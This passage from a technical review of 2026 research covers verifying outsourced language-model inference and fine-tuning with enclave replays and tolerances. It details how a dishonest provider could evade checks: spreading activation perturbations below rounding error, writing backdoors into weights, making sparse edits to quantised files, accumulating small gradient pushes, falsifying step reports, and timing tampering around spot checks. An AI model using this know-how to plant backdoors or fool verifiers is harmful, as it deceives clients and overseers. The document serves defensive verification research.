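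Jin and colleagues expressed the perturbation at each edge as a share of the L2 norm of the activations there, and reported the largest and smallest shares across all edges. They measured honest error the same way, as the relative L2 error between the GPU's recorded values and the enclave's recomputed values when there was no tampering. They did this in bfloat16, float32 and float64, with several block sizes.

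### Later layers and larger blocks

The largest perturbations mostly occurred at early edges and the smallest at late ones. Jin and colleagues attribute this to distance from the output. A change near the end of the model acts almost directly on the final scores, while an early change passes through dozens of layers, each of which adds its own result.

The smallest perturbation at any edge would not change the answer by itself, because the simulated provider used all the edges together. For small changes, the effects roughly add up. If a perturbation of relative size *r* at edge *b* can narrow the gap between two scores by at most *s*_b · *r*_b, the provider needs

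*s*₁*r*₁ + *s*₂*r*₂ + … + *s*_B*r*_B ≥ *G*

where *G* is the original gap and *B* is the number of edges. Suppose the gap is 4 and *s* is 100 at every edge. A provider that alters one edge needs a perturbation of 0.04. If it spreads the work equally over eight edges, it needs only 0.005 at each. The provider can therefore choose between one block with a large error, which a spot check is less likely to select, and many blocks with small errors, which are harder to distinguish from rounding.

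This also helps explain the effect of block size. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 edges with one-layer blocks but only eight with four-layer blocks. With the tampering spread over fewer edges, the smallest perturbations became larger. The largest ones became smaller because the first edge moved from after layer 1 to after layer 4, closer to the output.

Honest error also grew with block size because the enclave performed more operations before each comparison. A larger block therefore makes the smallest perturbations easier to see but requires a looser tolerance. Changing the block size does not reliably separate tampering from honest work, and smaller blocks add more overhead for the provider.

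### Overlap in bfloat16, separation in float32

In bfloat16, many of the harmful perturbations were within or close to the range of rounding error in honest computation, so a verifier could not have set a tolerance that caught them without also rejecting many honest results.

Other measurements confirm that honest runs can differ greatly in everyday use. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* compared honest runs of several language models in bfloat16 and coarser formats. A major update to NVIDIA's software libraries changed the models' internal activations by 1% to 5% of their length. To accept both versions, a verifier would need a tolerance of up to 0.05, unless it required the provider to declare its software version.

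Float32 reduced honest error by three to four orders of magnitude, leaving it orders of magnitude smaller than the smallest harmful perturbation in every configuration. Float64 reduced the error further, but Jin and colleagues found this unnecessary. They conclude that inference verification requires at least float32. In AFTUNE's tests of altered weights, however, the margin was wide even in bfloat16.

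A more precise number format helps because it shrinks rounding error but barely reduces the effect of a deliberate change. That effect depends mainly on the model's weights and input.

The thousandfold drop in error also suggests that the GPU really used float32. For nominal float32 multiplication, NVIDIA chips often use a reduced format that keeps only three more bits than bfloat16, which makes it about eight times as precise. If the GPU had used that format while the enclave calculated in full float32, the error would be unlikely to have fallen that far.

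The bfloat16 result is more certain than the float32 result, because a better search could only find smaller harmful changes. A better attack or a different pair of processors could narrow the float32 margin, but that margin is several orders of magnitude, which is large enough to allow for both.

Yao and colleagues also found no successful attacks against measured float32 thresholds, but their failed attacks on Qwen3-8B closed about a tenth of the gap between the scores, which implies a margin closer to tenfold. One likely reason for the difference is that TAO gives the provider more places to tamper. It allows a small error at each of more than a thousand operators, while AFTUNE allows one at each block edge. With more places to tamper, the provider needs a smaller change at each one, as the sum above shows.

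The margin also shrinks when the model is less sure of its answer. A 60–40 decision has a gap of 0.4, so the provider can reverse it with about a tenth of the perturbation needed for a gap of 4. A tenfold margin might not protect that decision, though a margin of several orders of magnitude would.

### Time to compute a perturbation

Jin and colleagues also argue that a provider who serves requests in real time has too little time to compute a perturbation. They call this a mitigation, not a guarantee.

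The argument is somewhat persuasive because a perturbation that works for one claim may not work for another, so the provider has to search separately for each input. Each step of projected gradient descent requires a forward pass and a backward pass, which together take about three times as long as the forward pass alone. If a forward pass takes 0.34 seconds, as an unrecorded request to Llama-3.1-8B did, ten steps take about 10 seconds. Someone chatting with the model would notice if every answer took that long.

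A saboteur doesn't need to alter every answer, though. One slow response among thousands could easily be blamed on a busy server. Many jobs also aren't urgent. For example, an insurer that submits its claims overnight wouldn't notice a delay of a few minutes.

The provider might also know the input in advance. If it wants a particular fraudulent claim approved, an accomplice may have written that claim. The insurer's instructions to the model are probably the same for every claim, and the provider has already seen them. It could then compute the perturbation days earlier and add it without noticeable delay.

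Even when the input is new, the provider may need to search for an effective change only once per request, so the delay doesn't grow with the length of the answer. In November 2026, *The Blind Spots of Detection* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported that changes optimised once per request, while the model read the prompt, could disrupt language models without exceeding the numerical differences between GPUs in honest runs. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

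The insurer could demand the hashes and the answer within a second or two of sending each claim. This deadline would hinder a provider that sees a claim for the first time, but not one that had prepared for it. It would also penalise honest providers during busy periods. A client that has to use bfloat16 gains some protection from a deadline, but not enough to justify a loose tolerance when checking important decisions.

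### What float32 costs a service

AFTUNE's low inference overheads are for bfloat16, the format that Jin and colleagues found unsafe for verifying inference. They don't report how much slower the models run in float32, so a provider can't treat the 4% to 25% in the table as the full overhead of a secure check.

Float32 uses four bytes for each number instead of two. Llama-3.1-8B's 8 billion weights would take about 32 GB instead of 16 GB, and the recorded activations would also double in size. The enclave could hold only about half as many layers at a time.

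When a model writes an answer token by token, the GPU often spends more time reading the weights from memory than calculating with them, so doubling the size of the weights can nearly double the time for each token. Processing a long prompt depends more on calculation speed, and the slowdown there may be greater because a GPU's matrix units get much of their speed from coarser formats. A service that runs in 8-bit or 4-bit formats would lose even more speed.

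Yuan and colleagues proposed LayerCast, which stores the weights in a 16-bit format but calculates in float32. This saves memory, but the calculations still take longer than in bfloat16. The provider would also have to keep the activations in float32 when recording them and passing them between blocks, because rounding them to bfloat16 would bring back much of the error.

*MarginGate* (2026) criticises methods like LayerCast for using extra precision at every token, although honest rounding can change the answer only when the leading scores are close. Using extra precision only at those tokens might make honest output consistent. But it would not stop a dishonest provider from using a bfloat16 tolerance to change the answer at other tokens, even where the gap between the leading scores is much larger.

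The insurer could instead pay for float32 only on claims above a certain amount and accept bfloat16 for the rest. If a provider secretly used bfloat16 for the larger claims, a replay would expose it, because the errors would be around a thousand times larger than float32 normally produces. The provider could still tamper with the smaller claims, where the insurer would have less to lose.

A service that must keep bfloat16 could also try to remove the rounding differences, for example with batch-invariant software, which adds numbers in the same order however many requests the GPU handles together. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* cites a throughput loss of about 20% for one such system, while the developers of DeepSeek-V4, a language model, report minimal overhead for theirs. Batch-invariant software makes it easier to repeat a result exactly on the same type of GPU, but it doesn't make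 an Intel processor round like an NVIDIA chip, so AFTUNE's enclave would still need a tolerance.

The other way is to reproduce the GPU's own rounding, which requires no change to the provider's normal calculations. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* found that runs matched bit for bit, even on different physical cards, when they used the same GPU type, software, number format, division of work among GPUs, and batch size. Most of these stay fixed while a service runs, so the provider would mainly have to record one extra integer, the batch size, for each pass.

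The paper's emulator runs entirely on an ordinary processor, so an enclave like AFTUNE's could in principle use it and compare hashes instead of distances. Most of its tests covered individual parts of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, and one complete pass through the model. The emulator can't predict the results of certain programs for integer-format weights, because parts of the GPU add their results in whatever order they finish. A provider would have to avoid those programs, which it could do for Qwen3-8B by switching to another program for the same weights.

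## March to October 2026: Parameter poisoning, weight tolerances and the odds of a spot check

A provider that perturbs activations has to do so for every answer it wants to change, but altering the weights once during training can affect every answer the model later gives. In both cases, only the block where the change happened would fail a replay.

In March 2026, alongside their activation tests, Jin and colleagues searched for the smallest weight changes that do harm. The changes they found were orders of magnitude larger than the error between honest runs, even in bfloat16, so a tolerance set between the two could catch them without flagging honest runs. However, the search may have missed smaller harmful changes. A client that replays only a sample of the blocks can also miss a change of any size.

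### A backdoor and a single wrong answer

For a backdoor, the simulated provider picked a trigger, such as a particular word, and a wrong answer. It then looked for the smallest weight change Δθ that produced this answer whenever the trigger appeared and left ordinary answers intact:

minimise ‖Δθ‖₂ such that *f*(*x*′; θ + Δθ) = *y*′ and *L*(*x*; θ + Δθ) ≈ 0

Here θ stands for the original weights, *f* for the model's answer, *x*′ for an input with the trigger, *y*′ for the provider's chosen answer, and *L* for the loss on ordinary inputs *x*.

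In the other test, the model only had to give a wrong answer on one chosen input *x*₁:

minimise ‖Δθ‖₂ such that *f*(*x*₁; θ + Δθ) = *y*₁, where *y*₁ is wrong

This would be enough to get one fraudulent claim approved. The formula includes no condition for other inputs, so the change might also alter the answers to those inputs.

The provider could change every weight at once. It used ordinary gradient descent, with a penalty that grew with the size of the change, and optimised each attack for a single input. Jin and colleagues divided the size of each change by the length of the original weight vector, then compared the result with the relative L2 error in the weights after an honest replay of a training block. At every block size, this error was far smaller than the changes needed for either goal.

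### Why bfloat16 does less harm to a weight check

The likely reason is that fine-tuning barely changes the weights, although this explanation is inferred from the experiment's settings. When the enclave replays inference, it recalculates every activation, so rounding can affect all of them. When it replays training, it starts from the provider's exact recorded weights and adds a few much smaller updates, so rounding affects only the updates.

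The coarseness of bfloat16 may even help. For a weight of 0.02, the neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 away, so rounding erases any update smaller than 0.00006. The language models were trained at a learning rate of 0.00001, so the gradient for this weight would have to exceed 6 to change it. Gradients for single weights are usually far smaller. If AFTUNE kept the weights themselves in bfloat16, as its storage figures of about two bytes per weight suggest, most weights would stay unchanged on both the GPU and the enclave.

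Occasionally, an update would fall so close to a rounding boundary that the two machines would differ by one step, or 0.6% of this weight. If that happened to one weight in 10,000, the relative L2 error would be 0.006 × √(1/10,000) = 0.00006. If every activation in a block were off by 0.6%, the error would be 0.006, a hundred times larger.

Other training jobs may behave differently. A higher learning rate pushes more weights across rounding boundaries. AdamW scales its updates so that even weights with tiny gradients move noticeably. Where a gradient is almost zero, rounding could decide its sign and push the two copies in opposite directions. Jin and colleagues used plain gradient descent by default in their experiments, so a client that trains with AdamW would have to measure honest error again before setting a tolerance.

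### How small a harmful change can be

Jin and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the change a provider needs, because an attack usually has to work on many inputs, which takes a larger change than one input does. But as in the activation tests, a better search might find a smaller change, so the measured sizes are an upper bound on the minimum for one input.

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, worked from the opposite direction and derived sizes below which a change cannot succeed. The simplest case is the last layer, which multiplies a vector of activations *z* by a matrix of weights *W* to get the scores. To close a gap *G* between two scores, a change to this matrix needs a length of at least

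‖Δ*W*‖₂ ≥ *G* / (√2 · ‖*z*‖₂)

The √2 appears because the most efficient change lowers the leading score and raises the competing score by equal amounts. If the gap is 4 and the activations have a length of 100, the minimum change is 4/(100√2), or about 0.028.

For changes anywhere in a network, they replace ‖*z*‖₂ with a number *L* that limits how far the scores can move per unit of weight change. They tested this on one picture with the image classifier ResNet-18. The gap was 2.55 and *L* was about 564, so no weight change shorter than 0.0032 could alter the answer. When they pruned the network by setting some of its weights to zero, the answer changed at a length of 0.0914, almost 30 times the bound. The theory cannot be used to tell which changes between those two sizes are safe. They also estimated *L* at the network's current weights, so the bound's accuracy depends on that estimate.

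They tested how close a search comes to the true minimum by building a five-layer network that sorts points in a plane into four classes. For each layer, they calculated the smallest change that would produce a particular set of wrong scores. They then searched for a change that flipped the class, with a weak or a strong penalty on the size of the change.

| Layer changed | Calculated minimum | Search with weak penalty | Search with strong penalty |
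|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.566 | No flip |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.654 | No flip |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.264 | No flip |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.195 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.406 | 0.112 |

With the weak penalty, the search stopped at 1.3 to 3.9 times the minimum. With the strong one, it came within 7% of the minimum in the last two layers and failed in the others. When Evans and Tanner doubled the strong penalty, the search failed in every layer.

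A fourfold overestimate would not eliminate a margin of several orders of magnitude. But a search over the 8 billion weights of Llama-3.1-8B might miss the minimum by much more than a search over a toy network, and nobody can calculate the exact minimum for Llama-3.1-8B to check. For language models, Evans and Tanner offer their formula only as an approximate guide to which layers are most sensitive. In the language model Phi-2, the later layers were the most sensitive.

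A provider can also shrink the change by spreading it across layers. As Evans and Tanner let the search change more layers of a ten-layer network together, the total length of the change needed to flip one point fell. Jin and colleagues allowed for this by letting the provider change all the weights.

The size of the weight change needed also depends on the trigger. *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency* (2021) used a simple linear classifier to argue that a small change is enough if the trigger is strong and sits where ordinary data hardly vary, such as a blank corner of a picture or a rare word. If ordinary claims never contain a certain word, the model's weight for that word can change without affecting them. The stronger the word's signal, the less the weight has to change. A search with one trigger therefore cannot establish the smallest change needed across all triggers.

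### Large changes to a few weights

AFTUNE compares each layer's weights by a single relative L2 error, which can hide a change to a small part of the layer. The bound for the last layer gives an idea of how much. Suppose this layer has 128,000 rows, one per token, of 4,096 weights each, roughly as in Llama-3.1-8B, and a typical weight is 0.02. The smallest change that closes a gap of 4 has length 0.028 and affects only two rows.

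| Weights compared | Their length | Relative size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| The two altered rows | 1.8 | 1.6% |
| The whole last layer | 458 | 0.006% |
| All 8 billion weights | 1,800 | 0.0016% |

A percentile profile would reveal this change only if it included the very largest differences, because the two rows contain about 1 in 64,000 of the layer's entries. A verifier that compared each row separately would find the change more easily.

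*Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (2020), an early study of backdoors made by limited weight changes, measured each change by the sum of the absolute differences, the Euclidean length and the largest single difference, each as a percentage of the same measure for the original weights. Using all three makes it harder to mistake a concentrated change for a small one.

Dividing by the length of the weights causes another difficulty, because honest training may move them very little. If the gradient has a length of 1 and the learning rate is 0.00001, one update has a length of 0.00001. The weights in the table have a length of 1,800, so that update moves them by about 6 parts in a billion. Over the eight steps of an AFTUNE block, they would move by at most 45 parts in a billion. A check with a tolerance of one part in a million would accept a record in which the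 weights had not moved at all, or had moved 20 times as far in the wrong direction.

Skipping the updates would save the provider little, since it would still have to record correct activations and gradients. Steering the updates is more worrying. A check with a tolerance of one part in a million would reject the change in the table, 16 parts in a million, if the provider made it all at once. Experiments in June 2026 tested whether changes that are each within the tolerance can add up over many steps.

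For proof-of-learning, Fang and colleagues proposed scaling the tolerance to the update instead of the weights. That would avoid the problem in principle, but in bfloat16 an honest trainer's rounding error could be as large as the update.

### Two published backdoors

Jin and colleagues also tested AFTUNE against two existing methods that write a backdoor directly into a model's weights. *BadEdit* (2024) does this with only 15 examples. In the language models GPT2-XL and GPT-J, it lowered performance on ordinary inputs by less than 1%, while other methods given the same few examples lowered it by up to 87%. Concept-ROT (2025) uses a topic as its trigger instead of a fixed word, and Jin and colleagues used computer science as the topic.

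They applied both methods to layers 7 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and had the verifier replay the two affected blocks. Both attacks produced large deviations from the clean values, so a verifier that picked either block would have caught them.

*BadEdit* is hard to notice by asking the model questions, but a replay compares numbers, and the method is not designed to keep those within a tolerance. A provider that knew the tolerance would design its edit differently, so the searches for minimal changes are better evidence about such a provider than these two tests, even though the searches may not have found the true minimum.

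### The chance that a spot check misses

If the verifier replays only some of the blocks, a provider may not need to keep its changes small. It can make one large change and hope the verifier doesn't replay that block.

Suppose a training run has *N* blocks, the provider has tampered with *k* of them, and the verifier replays *s* at random. The chance that the first block it picks is honest is (*N* − *k*)/*N*. If so, the chance for the next is (*N* − *k* − 1)/(*N* − 1), and so on. The tampering escapes if every chosen block is honest:

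P(miss) = (*N* − *k*)/*N* · (*N* − *k* − 1)/(*N* − 1) · … · (*N* − *k* − *s* + 1)/(*N* − *s* + 1)

For a large run, there is a simpler approximation. If the verifier replays a share π = *s*/*N* of the blocks, each altered block escapes with a probability of 1 − π, so

P(miss) ≈ (1 − π)*ᵏ*

In an example from Jin and colleagues, the provider tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the client checks ten. The chance that all ten are untampered is about 35%, so the client detects the tampering about 65% of the time. A provider that skips work to save money has to tamper with many blocks, so a modest sample will probably expose it. The table shows how quickly the chance of detection falls when fewer blocks are wrong.

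| Altered blocks | Share to replay for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 1 | 95% |

Exact replay does not change these odds. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that repeats parts of a fine-tuning run bit for bit on matching hardware and software, so it needs no tolerance. The system reproduced all 2,100 steps tested on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Repeatable arithmetic and record-keeping together slowed training of a 7-billion-weight model by 13% to 50%, with the larger figure for longer texts.

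If one step in a 200-step run is wrong, ten random checks have a 5% chance of picking it. The chance of picking at least one wrong step is 22.8% if five are wrong and 40.9% if ten are. To have a 90% chance of picking a single wrong step, the verifier needs to check 180 steps, so it may as well replay the whole run in order.

The real odds are somewhat better, because a check replays every step from the last saved state up to the chosen one. When Xia and colleagues saved the state every five steps, ten random checks had a 55% chance of covering at least one of five skipped updates.

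Block size can also help. Jin and colleagues considered a provider that changes 10% of a model's parameters at a single training step. In a model with 32 layers, that is slightly more than three layers' worth. The provider can fit it into one four-layer block, but it needs two blocks if each covers two layers. If the verifier replays half of all blocks, the chance of detection is

- **Four-layer blocks:** 1 − ½ = 50%
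- **Two-layer blocks:** 1 − (½)² = 75%

Smaller blocks help here only because the change is too big to fit in one block. A provider that edits a single matrix changes only one block at either block size and goes undetected half the time. For Llama-3.1-8B, moving from the default blocks to blocks of two layers and four steps also raised the recording overhead from 21% to 36% of training time.

For the insurer, one pass over 100,000 claims in batches of 16 takes 6,250 steps, or about 6,256 of AFTUNE's default blocks. Each block takes 48 seconds to replay, so replaying 1% of them takes 50 minutes and gives a 1% chance of catching a single altered block. Replaying them all takes about 84 hours. Ten enclaves could finish in a little over eight hours, not counting the time the provider needs to rebuild the weights between saved copies. That may be a reasonable amount of time to spend checking a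 model that will decide claims for years.

Jin and colleagues argue that even a small chance of detection deters cheating, because the provider cannot know which blocks the client will choose and a single detection destroys the client's trust. This works well against a provider that cheats routinely. If the chance of detection is 1% per job, a provider that cheats on 100 jobs has a 63% chance of being caught at least once.

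Sabotage may happen only once. If the chance of detection is 1%, it is profitable on average unless the penalty is at least 99 times the gain. Xia and colleagues note that economic deterrence depends on enforceable penalties. A corrupt employee may not care about penalties that fall on the company.

### Choosing which blocks to replay

A verifier can do much better than random sampling if it knows where the tampering has to appear. Poisoned training text must enter through the first layers, so Jin and colleagues recommend replaying the input block at every training step. If the provider trained on anything other than the client's data, either the recorded input does not match the client's hash or the block's output does not follow from that input. The insurer could check every step this way by replaying 782 blocks instead of 6,256, which would take about ten and a half hours of enclave time.

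A provider could also leave the text unchanged and alter only the correct answers the model learns from. The last layers use those answers to compute the loss, so the insurer would have to replay the final block at every step as well to catch the change. That would double the work but still cover only a quarter of all blocks.

To catch a provider that trains a different model altogether, Jin and colleagues suggest checking one block at each step, because every block would be wrong.

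An edit to the weights can happen in any layer and at any step, so no small set of blocks is certain to include it. Jin and colleagues recommend checking input blocks as a defense against backdoors in general, but this works only for backdoors that come from poisoned data. In their tests of the two published methods, the altered weights were in layers 7 to 10, which a verifier that replayed only the input blocks would never have examined.

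Xia and colleagues used the provider's own reports to look for suspicious steps. At each step, the provider records the loss and the length of the weight update, and commits to both. The verifier ranks the steps by how unusual these figures are. It makes 80% of its checks on the top 15% of steps and picks the steps for the other 20% at random from the whole run.

They tested the ranking on three fine-tuning runs of a model with 7 billion weights, altering five of the 200 steps in each. In one version, the provider used four times the agreed learning rate at those steps, and in the other it skipped their weight updates.

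| Alteration | Altered steps in the top 15% (three runs) | Checks for a 90% chance of picking one, guided by reports | The same, at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate × 4 | 3, 3, 3 | 19, 19, 19 | 74 |
| Skipped update | 0, 1, 0 | 92, 33, 92 | 74 |

Guided sampling needed about a quarter as many checks when the altered steps stood out, but when they did not, the verifier wasted most of its checks on honest steps. In timed audits of a smaller model, guidance cut the time by 49% and 67% for two learning-rate attacks and increased it by 38% for skipped updates. A client could not rely on those savings, because Xia and colleagues used their knowledge of the altered steps to decide how many checks to make.

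A large, sudden weight edit would stand out in an honest report, but the provider writes the report and can falsify it. In one audit, the provider reported an update of length zero, and the verifier exposed this because it happened to replay that step and measured 0.085. When Xia and colleagues replaced the reports for the altered steps with ordinary-looking figures, none of those steps ranked in the top 15%, and guided sampling again needed 92 checks. The verifier could measure updates from the saved weights instead of trusting the report, but that would bring back the weakness of proof-of-learning, where a provider could divert the verifier by including larger, genuine updates.

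If the client starts checking before training ends, the provider can watch when the enclave runs and which blocks it loads. Jin and colleagues warn that the provider could then tamper where checks seem less likely. They advise the client to wait until the provider has committed to everything, or else to change the sampling method often and pick blocks uniformly at random.

### Sparse edits in quantised model files

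In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (October 2026), Liu and Tsai examined weight tampering in a simpler setting. Many people run compressed copies of open models, often made by a third party that converts the published weights to about 4 bits each. A dishonest third party could alter some weights during the conversion. Anyone with the original weights can repeat the conversion, but the resulting file may not match because different compilers and processors can round differently. None of the 198 popular repositories they studied recorded the software environment needed to reproduce its file exactly.

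Liu and Tsai first measured how well the differences between honest conversions hide tampering. Between two honest conversions of a model with 1.5 billion weights, 0.22% of the 4-bit weights differed, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. Moving a weight by one 4-bit step typically changed it by 0.27 standard deviations, about 20 times as much. They therefore counted only the weights that had moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations. Across five pairs of honest conversions, up to 0.19% of the weights had moved that far. A dishonest converter could hide about two million random edits among the 1.1 billion 4-bit weights without exceeding that level.

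Well-chosen edits were more effective than random ones. Liu and Tsai changed weights in a single row of the table that links tokens to the model's internal vectors, which this model also uses to score the next token. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". No weight moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations, so neither the count nor a test for the largest single change detected the edit. Editing one row could close a gap of about 4 between two scores. The edit worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

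The table has about 150,000 rows, so the relative L2 error over all of it was at most about 0.1/√150,000, or 0.026%. This case concerns conversion, not training, so it does not contradict the margin that Jin and colleagues measured. But it confirms that a real language model's answer can change even when the relative L2 error over a whole tensor is small.

A random sample would probably miss the edit too. The file stores weights in groups of 256, and the altered row fills six groups. By the formula above, a verifier would have to check 39% of the file for a 95% chance of finding an altered group.

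Liu and Tsai give a similar calculation for a model with 7 billion weights, which has about 27 million groups. If a converter alters 100 of them, checking about 810,000 gives a 95% chance of detecting the change. That is only 3% of the file, but the verifier would still have to download all 14 GB of the original weights to confirm that the sampled groups came from the right ones. If fewer groups are altered, the verifier has to check more of the file, up to nearly all of it.

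They therefore recommend repeating the entire conversion and comparing hashes, because any edit, however small, causes a mismatch. In their main test, one compiler setting made the results identical on both types of processor and raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 0.06%, which was within the noise. Whoever converts the model also has to publish details that most model pages omit, such as which parts of the model were stored at higher precision. A conversion processes each weight once, on an ordinary processor, so a full check is far more practical than repeating a training run.

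A matching hash shows only that the converter was honest. Whoever made the original weights may have prepared them so that compression activates a backdoor. Evans and Tanner trained an image classifier in which a trigger worked on 10% of pictures, no more than chance, before they simplified the last layer and on 96% afterwards. An honest converter who simplified the layer in the same way would activate the backdoor without knowing it.

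## June 2026: Small gradient changes repeated over many training steps

A provider that trains a model can change it at every update, while a dishonest converter has only one file to edit. If each change is small enough to pass a replay, the provider can repeat it thousands of times.

Suppose a check accepts a relative difference of up to 10⁻⁵ in each interval between two saved states. A provider that always uses the whole allowance in the same direction could shift the weights by 1,000 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻² after 1,000 intervals. An honest provider's rounding errors of the same size point in unrelated directions, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of intervals, to about 3 × 10⁻⁴. The verifier does not measure either total, because every replay starts from the provider's recorded state, which already contains the earlier changes.

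The problem predates outsourced fine-tuning. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) studied training in which many workers, some of them malicious, send gradients to a central server. Honest gradients vary because each worker uses different examples, and an attacker can hide a small, constant bias inside that variation. They proved that if the server judges each round without using what workers sent in earlier rounds, attackers can cause an error that persists however long training continues. They proposed averaging each worker's gradients over time, which shrinks the random variation but leaves the constant bias intact, making it easier to detect.

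Xia and colleagues conclude that any tolerance lets small shifts accumulate, and they accept only exact matches. Su and colleagues kept a tolerance in their system, OVIG, and measured how far a provider could shift a model within that tolerance.

### How OVIG checks a stretch of training

1. The client publishes the training settings, the random seeds, the tolerance, and hashes of the starting model and the data. Together these fix every batch and every update in advance.
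2. The provider trains the model and saves the trainable weights every *s* steps. As in AFTUNE, neighbouring intervals share a saved state. The first saved state must match the starting model and the last must match the delivered one.
3. The provider posts hashes of the saved states on a blockchain, a public record that nobody can alter later. A random number that becomes available only afterwards decides which intervals the committee will replay.
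4. For each chosen interval, every committee member loads the starting state, repeats the *s* steps and obtains its own final weights. It then computes two gradients on the same batch, one at its own final weights and one at the provider's.
5. The member accepts the interval if the two gradients agree within the tolerance. The majority decides, and one rejected interval fails the whole job.

The provider never reports a gradient. Each member calculates both gradients on its own machine, so they differ almost entirely because the two sets of weights differ.

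The committee needs to see the weights and the training data, which would be a problem for the insurer and its provider. Most of its members also have to be honest. On the five-member committee that Su and colleagues use to estimate costs, three corrupt members could approve anything.

### Gradients instead of weights

If two sets of weights differ by a small amount δ, their gradients differ by approximately

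*g*(*W* + δ) − *g*(*W*) ≈ *H*δ

where *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Suppose two changes to the weights both have length 0.001. One points along a direction where the curvature is 100 and alters the gradient by 0.1. The other points along a direction where the curvature is 0.01 and alters it by 0.00001. A distance between weights treats the two as equal, while a distance between gradients gives far more importance to the first, which affects the training loss more.

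Su and colleagues also argue that operations such as clipping, which caps the length of a gradient, can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. This is a weaker reason to prefer gradients, because OVIG calculates its gradients from the final weights, so any shrinking affects them too.

Comparing gradients can miss some changes to the weights. A change along a flat direction of the loss barely alters the gradient, and a backdoor may be such a change because it is meant to leave the loss on ordinary data unaffected. If the provider changed only the weights for a word that is missing from the batch, the two gradients could be identical. Su and colleagues therefore limit their claim to "gradient-visible deviations". A verifier could address this by comparing the weights as well. In most of the paper's tests, the provider could train only one layer or a small part of one, and all other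 weights had to match the original, which left few places for such a change.

### Limits at 23 percentiles

OVIG compares gradients by percentile profile, as TAO does with activations. It checks the absolute and relative differences between the two gradients' entries at 23 percentiles. Unlike a single norm, the profile distinguishes small errors in many entries from large errors in a few.

The profile still allows almost 2% of the entries to rise to the largest permitted difference, because it sets no limit between the 98th and 100th percentiles. That is nearly 500,000 entries in the layer of Qwen3-4B that Su and colleagues checked most often, which has 24.9 million weights.

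To set the limits, the researchers replayed honest training on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. They took the largest difference at each entry, computed the percentiles of those values and multiplied them by a safety factor of 3. Honest differences were usually largest early in training, so a short early run gave stable limits. The limits are therefore looser than necessary later in training, when a provider has more room to tamper.

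Sorting all 24.9 million differences took 7.3 seconds per check. Sorting a random sample of 200,000 took 0.035 seconds and gave almost the same profile, with each percentile off by less than half a percentage point in rank at 99% confidence. If only 100 entries are wrong, the sample misses all of them 45% of the time, although a change to a few weights usually affects the gradients of many others.

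### How often honest work fails

Su and colleagues first measured false rejections without the safety factor. They calibrated the limits on 100 steps and tested the next 3,000 in each of seven configurations, where at most 0.433% of honest steps broke a limit. They then applied the safety factor and reused limits from one setting in another. Limits from one type of GPU rejected no honest intervals on two others. When the trained layers or the maximum text length changed, the limits rejected at most 0.1% of honest intervals. The false rejection rate was highest when the dataset changed, with limits set on mathematics problems rejecting 11 of 1,000 honest intervals of general instructions.

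These rates apply to single intervals, but one rejection fails the whole job. If the committee replays 25 intervals, an honest provider has a 2.5% chance of failing at a rate of 0.1% and a 24% chance at a rate of 1.1%. Observing no rejections in 1,000 intervals is still consistent with a rate of 0.3%, which would give an honest provider about a 7% chance of failing each job. A client that changes its data should therefore calibrate again.

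### Crude shortcuts

In the first attack test, a simulated provider tampered with 200 of 1,000 intervals in one of four ways. It left out one of the ten parts of each batch, reused an old gradient, computed in a 16-bit format while declaring float32, or altered the input slightly, for example by changing one token in a text. OVIG caught every altered interval and rejected no honest one, at interval lengths from 1 to 4,000 steps.

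The table shows by what factor the differences exceeded the tolerance with one-step intervals, averaged over the percentiles. Stable Diffusion is a model that generates images.

| Deviation | Qwen3-4B | ResNet-152 | BERT-large | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the batch left out | 39,000 | 1,300 | 22,000 | 180,000 |
| Old gradient reused | 300,000 | 8,300 | 64,000 | 2,400,000 |
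| 16-bit arithmetic | 9,500 | 13,000 | 2,200 | 22,000 |
| Altered input | 720 | 12,000 | 1,000 | 12,000 |

These margins leave a provider that wants to save money almost no chance of staying within the tolerance. But they apply to jobs declared in float32. In a coarser format, honest runs would differ more and the tolerance would grow, which might remove much of the smaller margins.

### A targeted push at the largest permitted strength

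A provider that wants to alter a particular answer can do all the agreed work and add a little to each update. In the adaptive test by Su and colleagues, the provider replaced the normal gradient *G* with

*G* + λ*G*_target

where *G*_target is the gradient that would teach the model the wrong answer. For the insurer, this could come from a copy of one fraudulent claim labelled "approve". The strength λ ranges from 0 to 1. At each step, the provider searched for the largest λ that would still pass the check.

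The researchers picked targets that favoured the provider. They trained each model honestly for 100 steps, ran it on 10,000 new samples and kept the 100 where the correct answer scored highest by the smallest margin. The second-highest answer for each sample became the target. Yao and colleagues picked their targets at random, so most of those targets scored far below the top answer. The provider then started again from the initial model and trained for 100 steps with the altered gradients.

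| Model | Success without a check | Success under OVIG | Mean rise in target's score without a check | Mean rise under OVIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 0% | 0.618 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| ResNet-152 | 100% | 0% | 2.47 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| BERT-large | 100% | 0% | 0.219 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

On Qwen3-4B, the largest attack strength that passed the check was around 10⁻⁶. The median attack closed about 1/70,000 of the gap between the two scores, whereas without a check it produced more than twice the change needed to close it.

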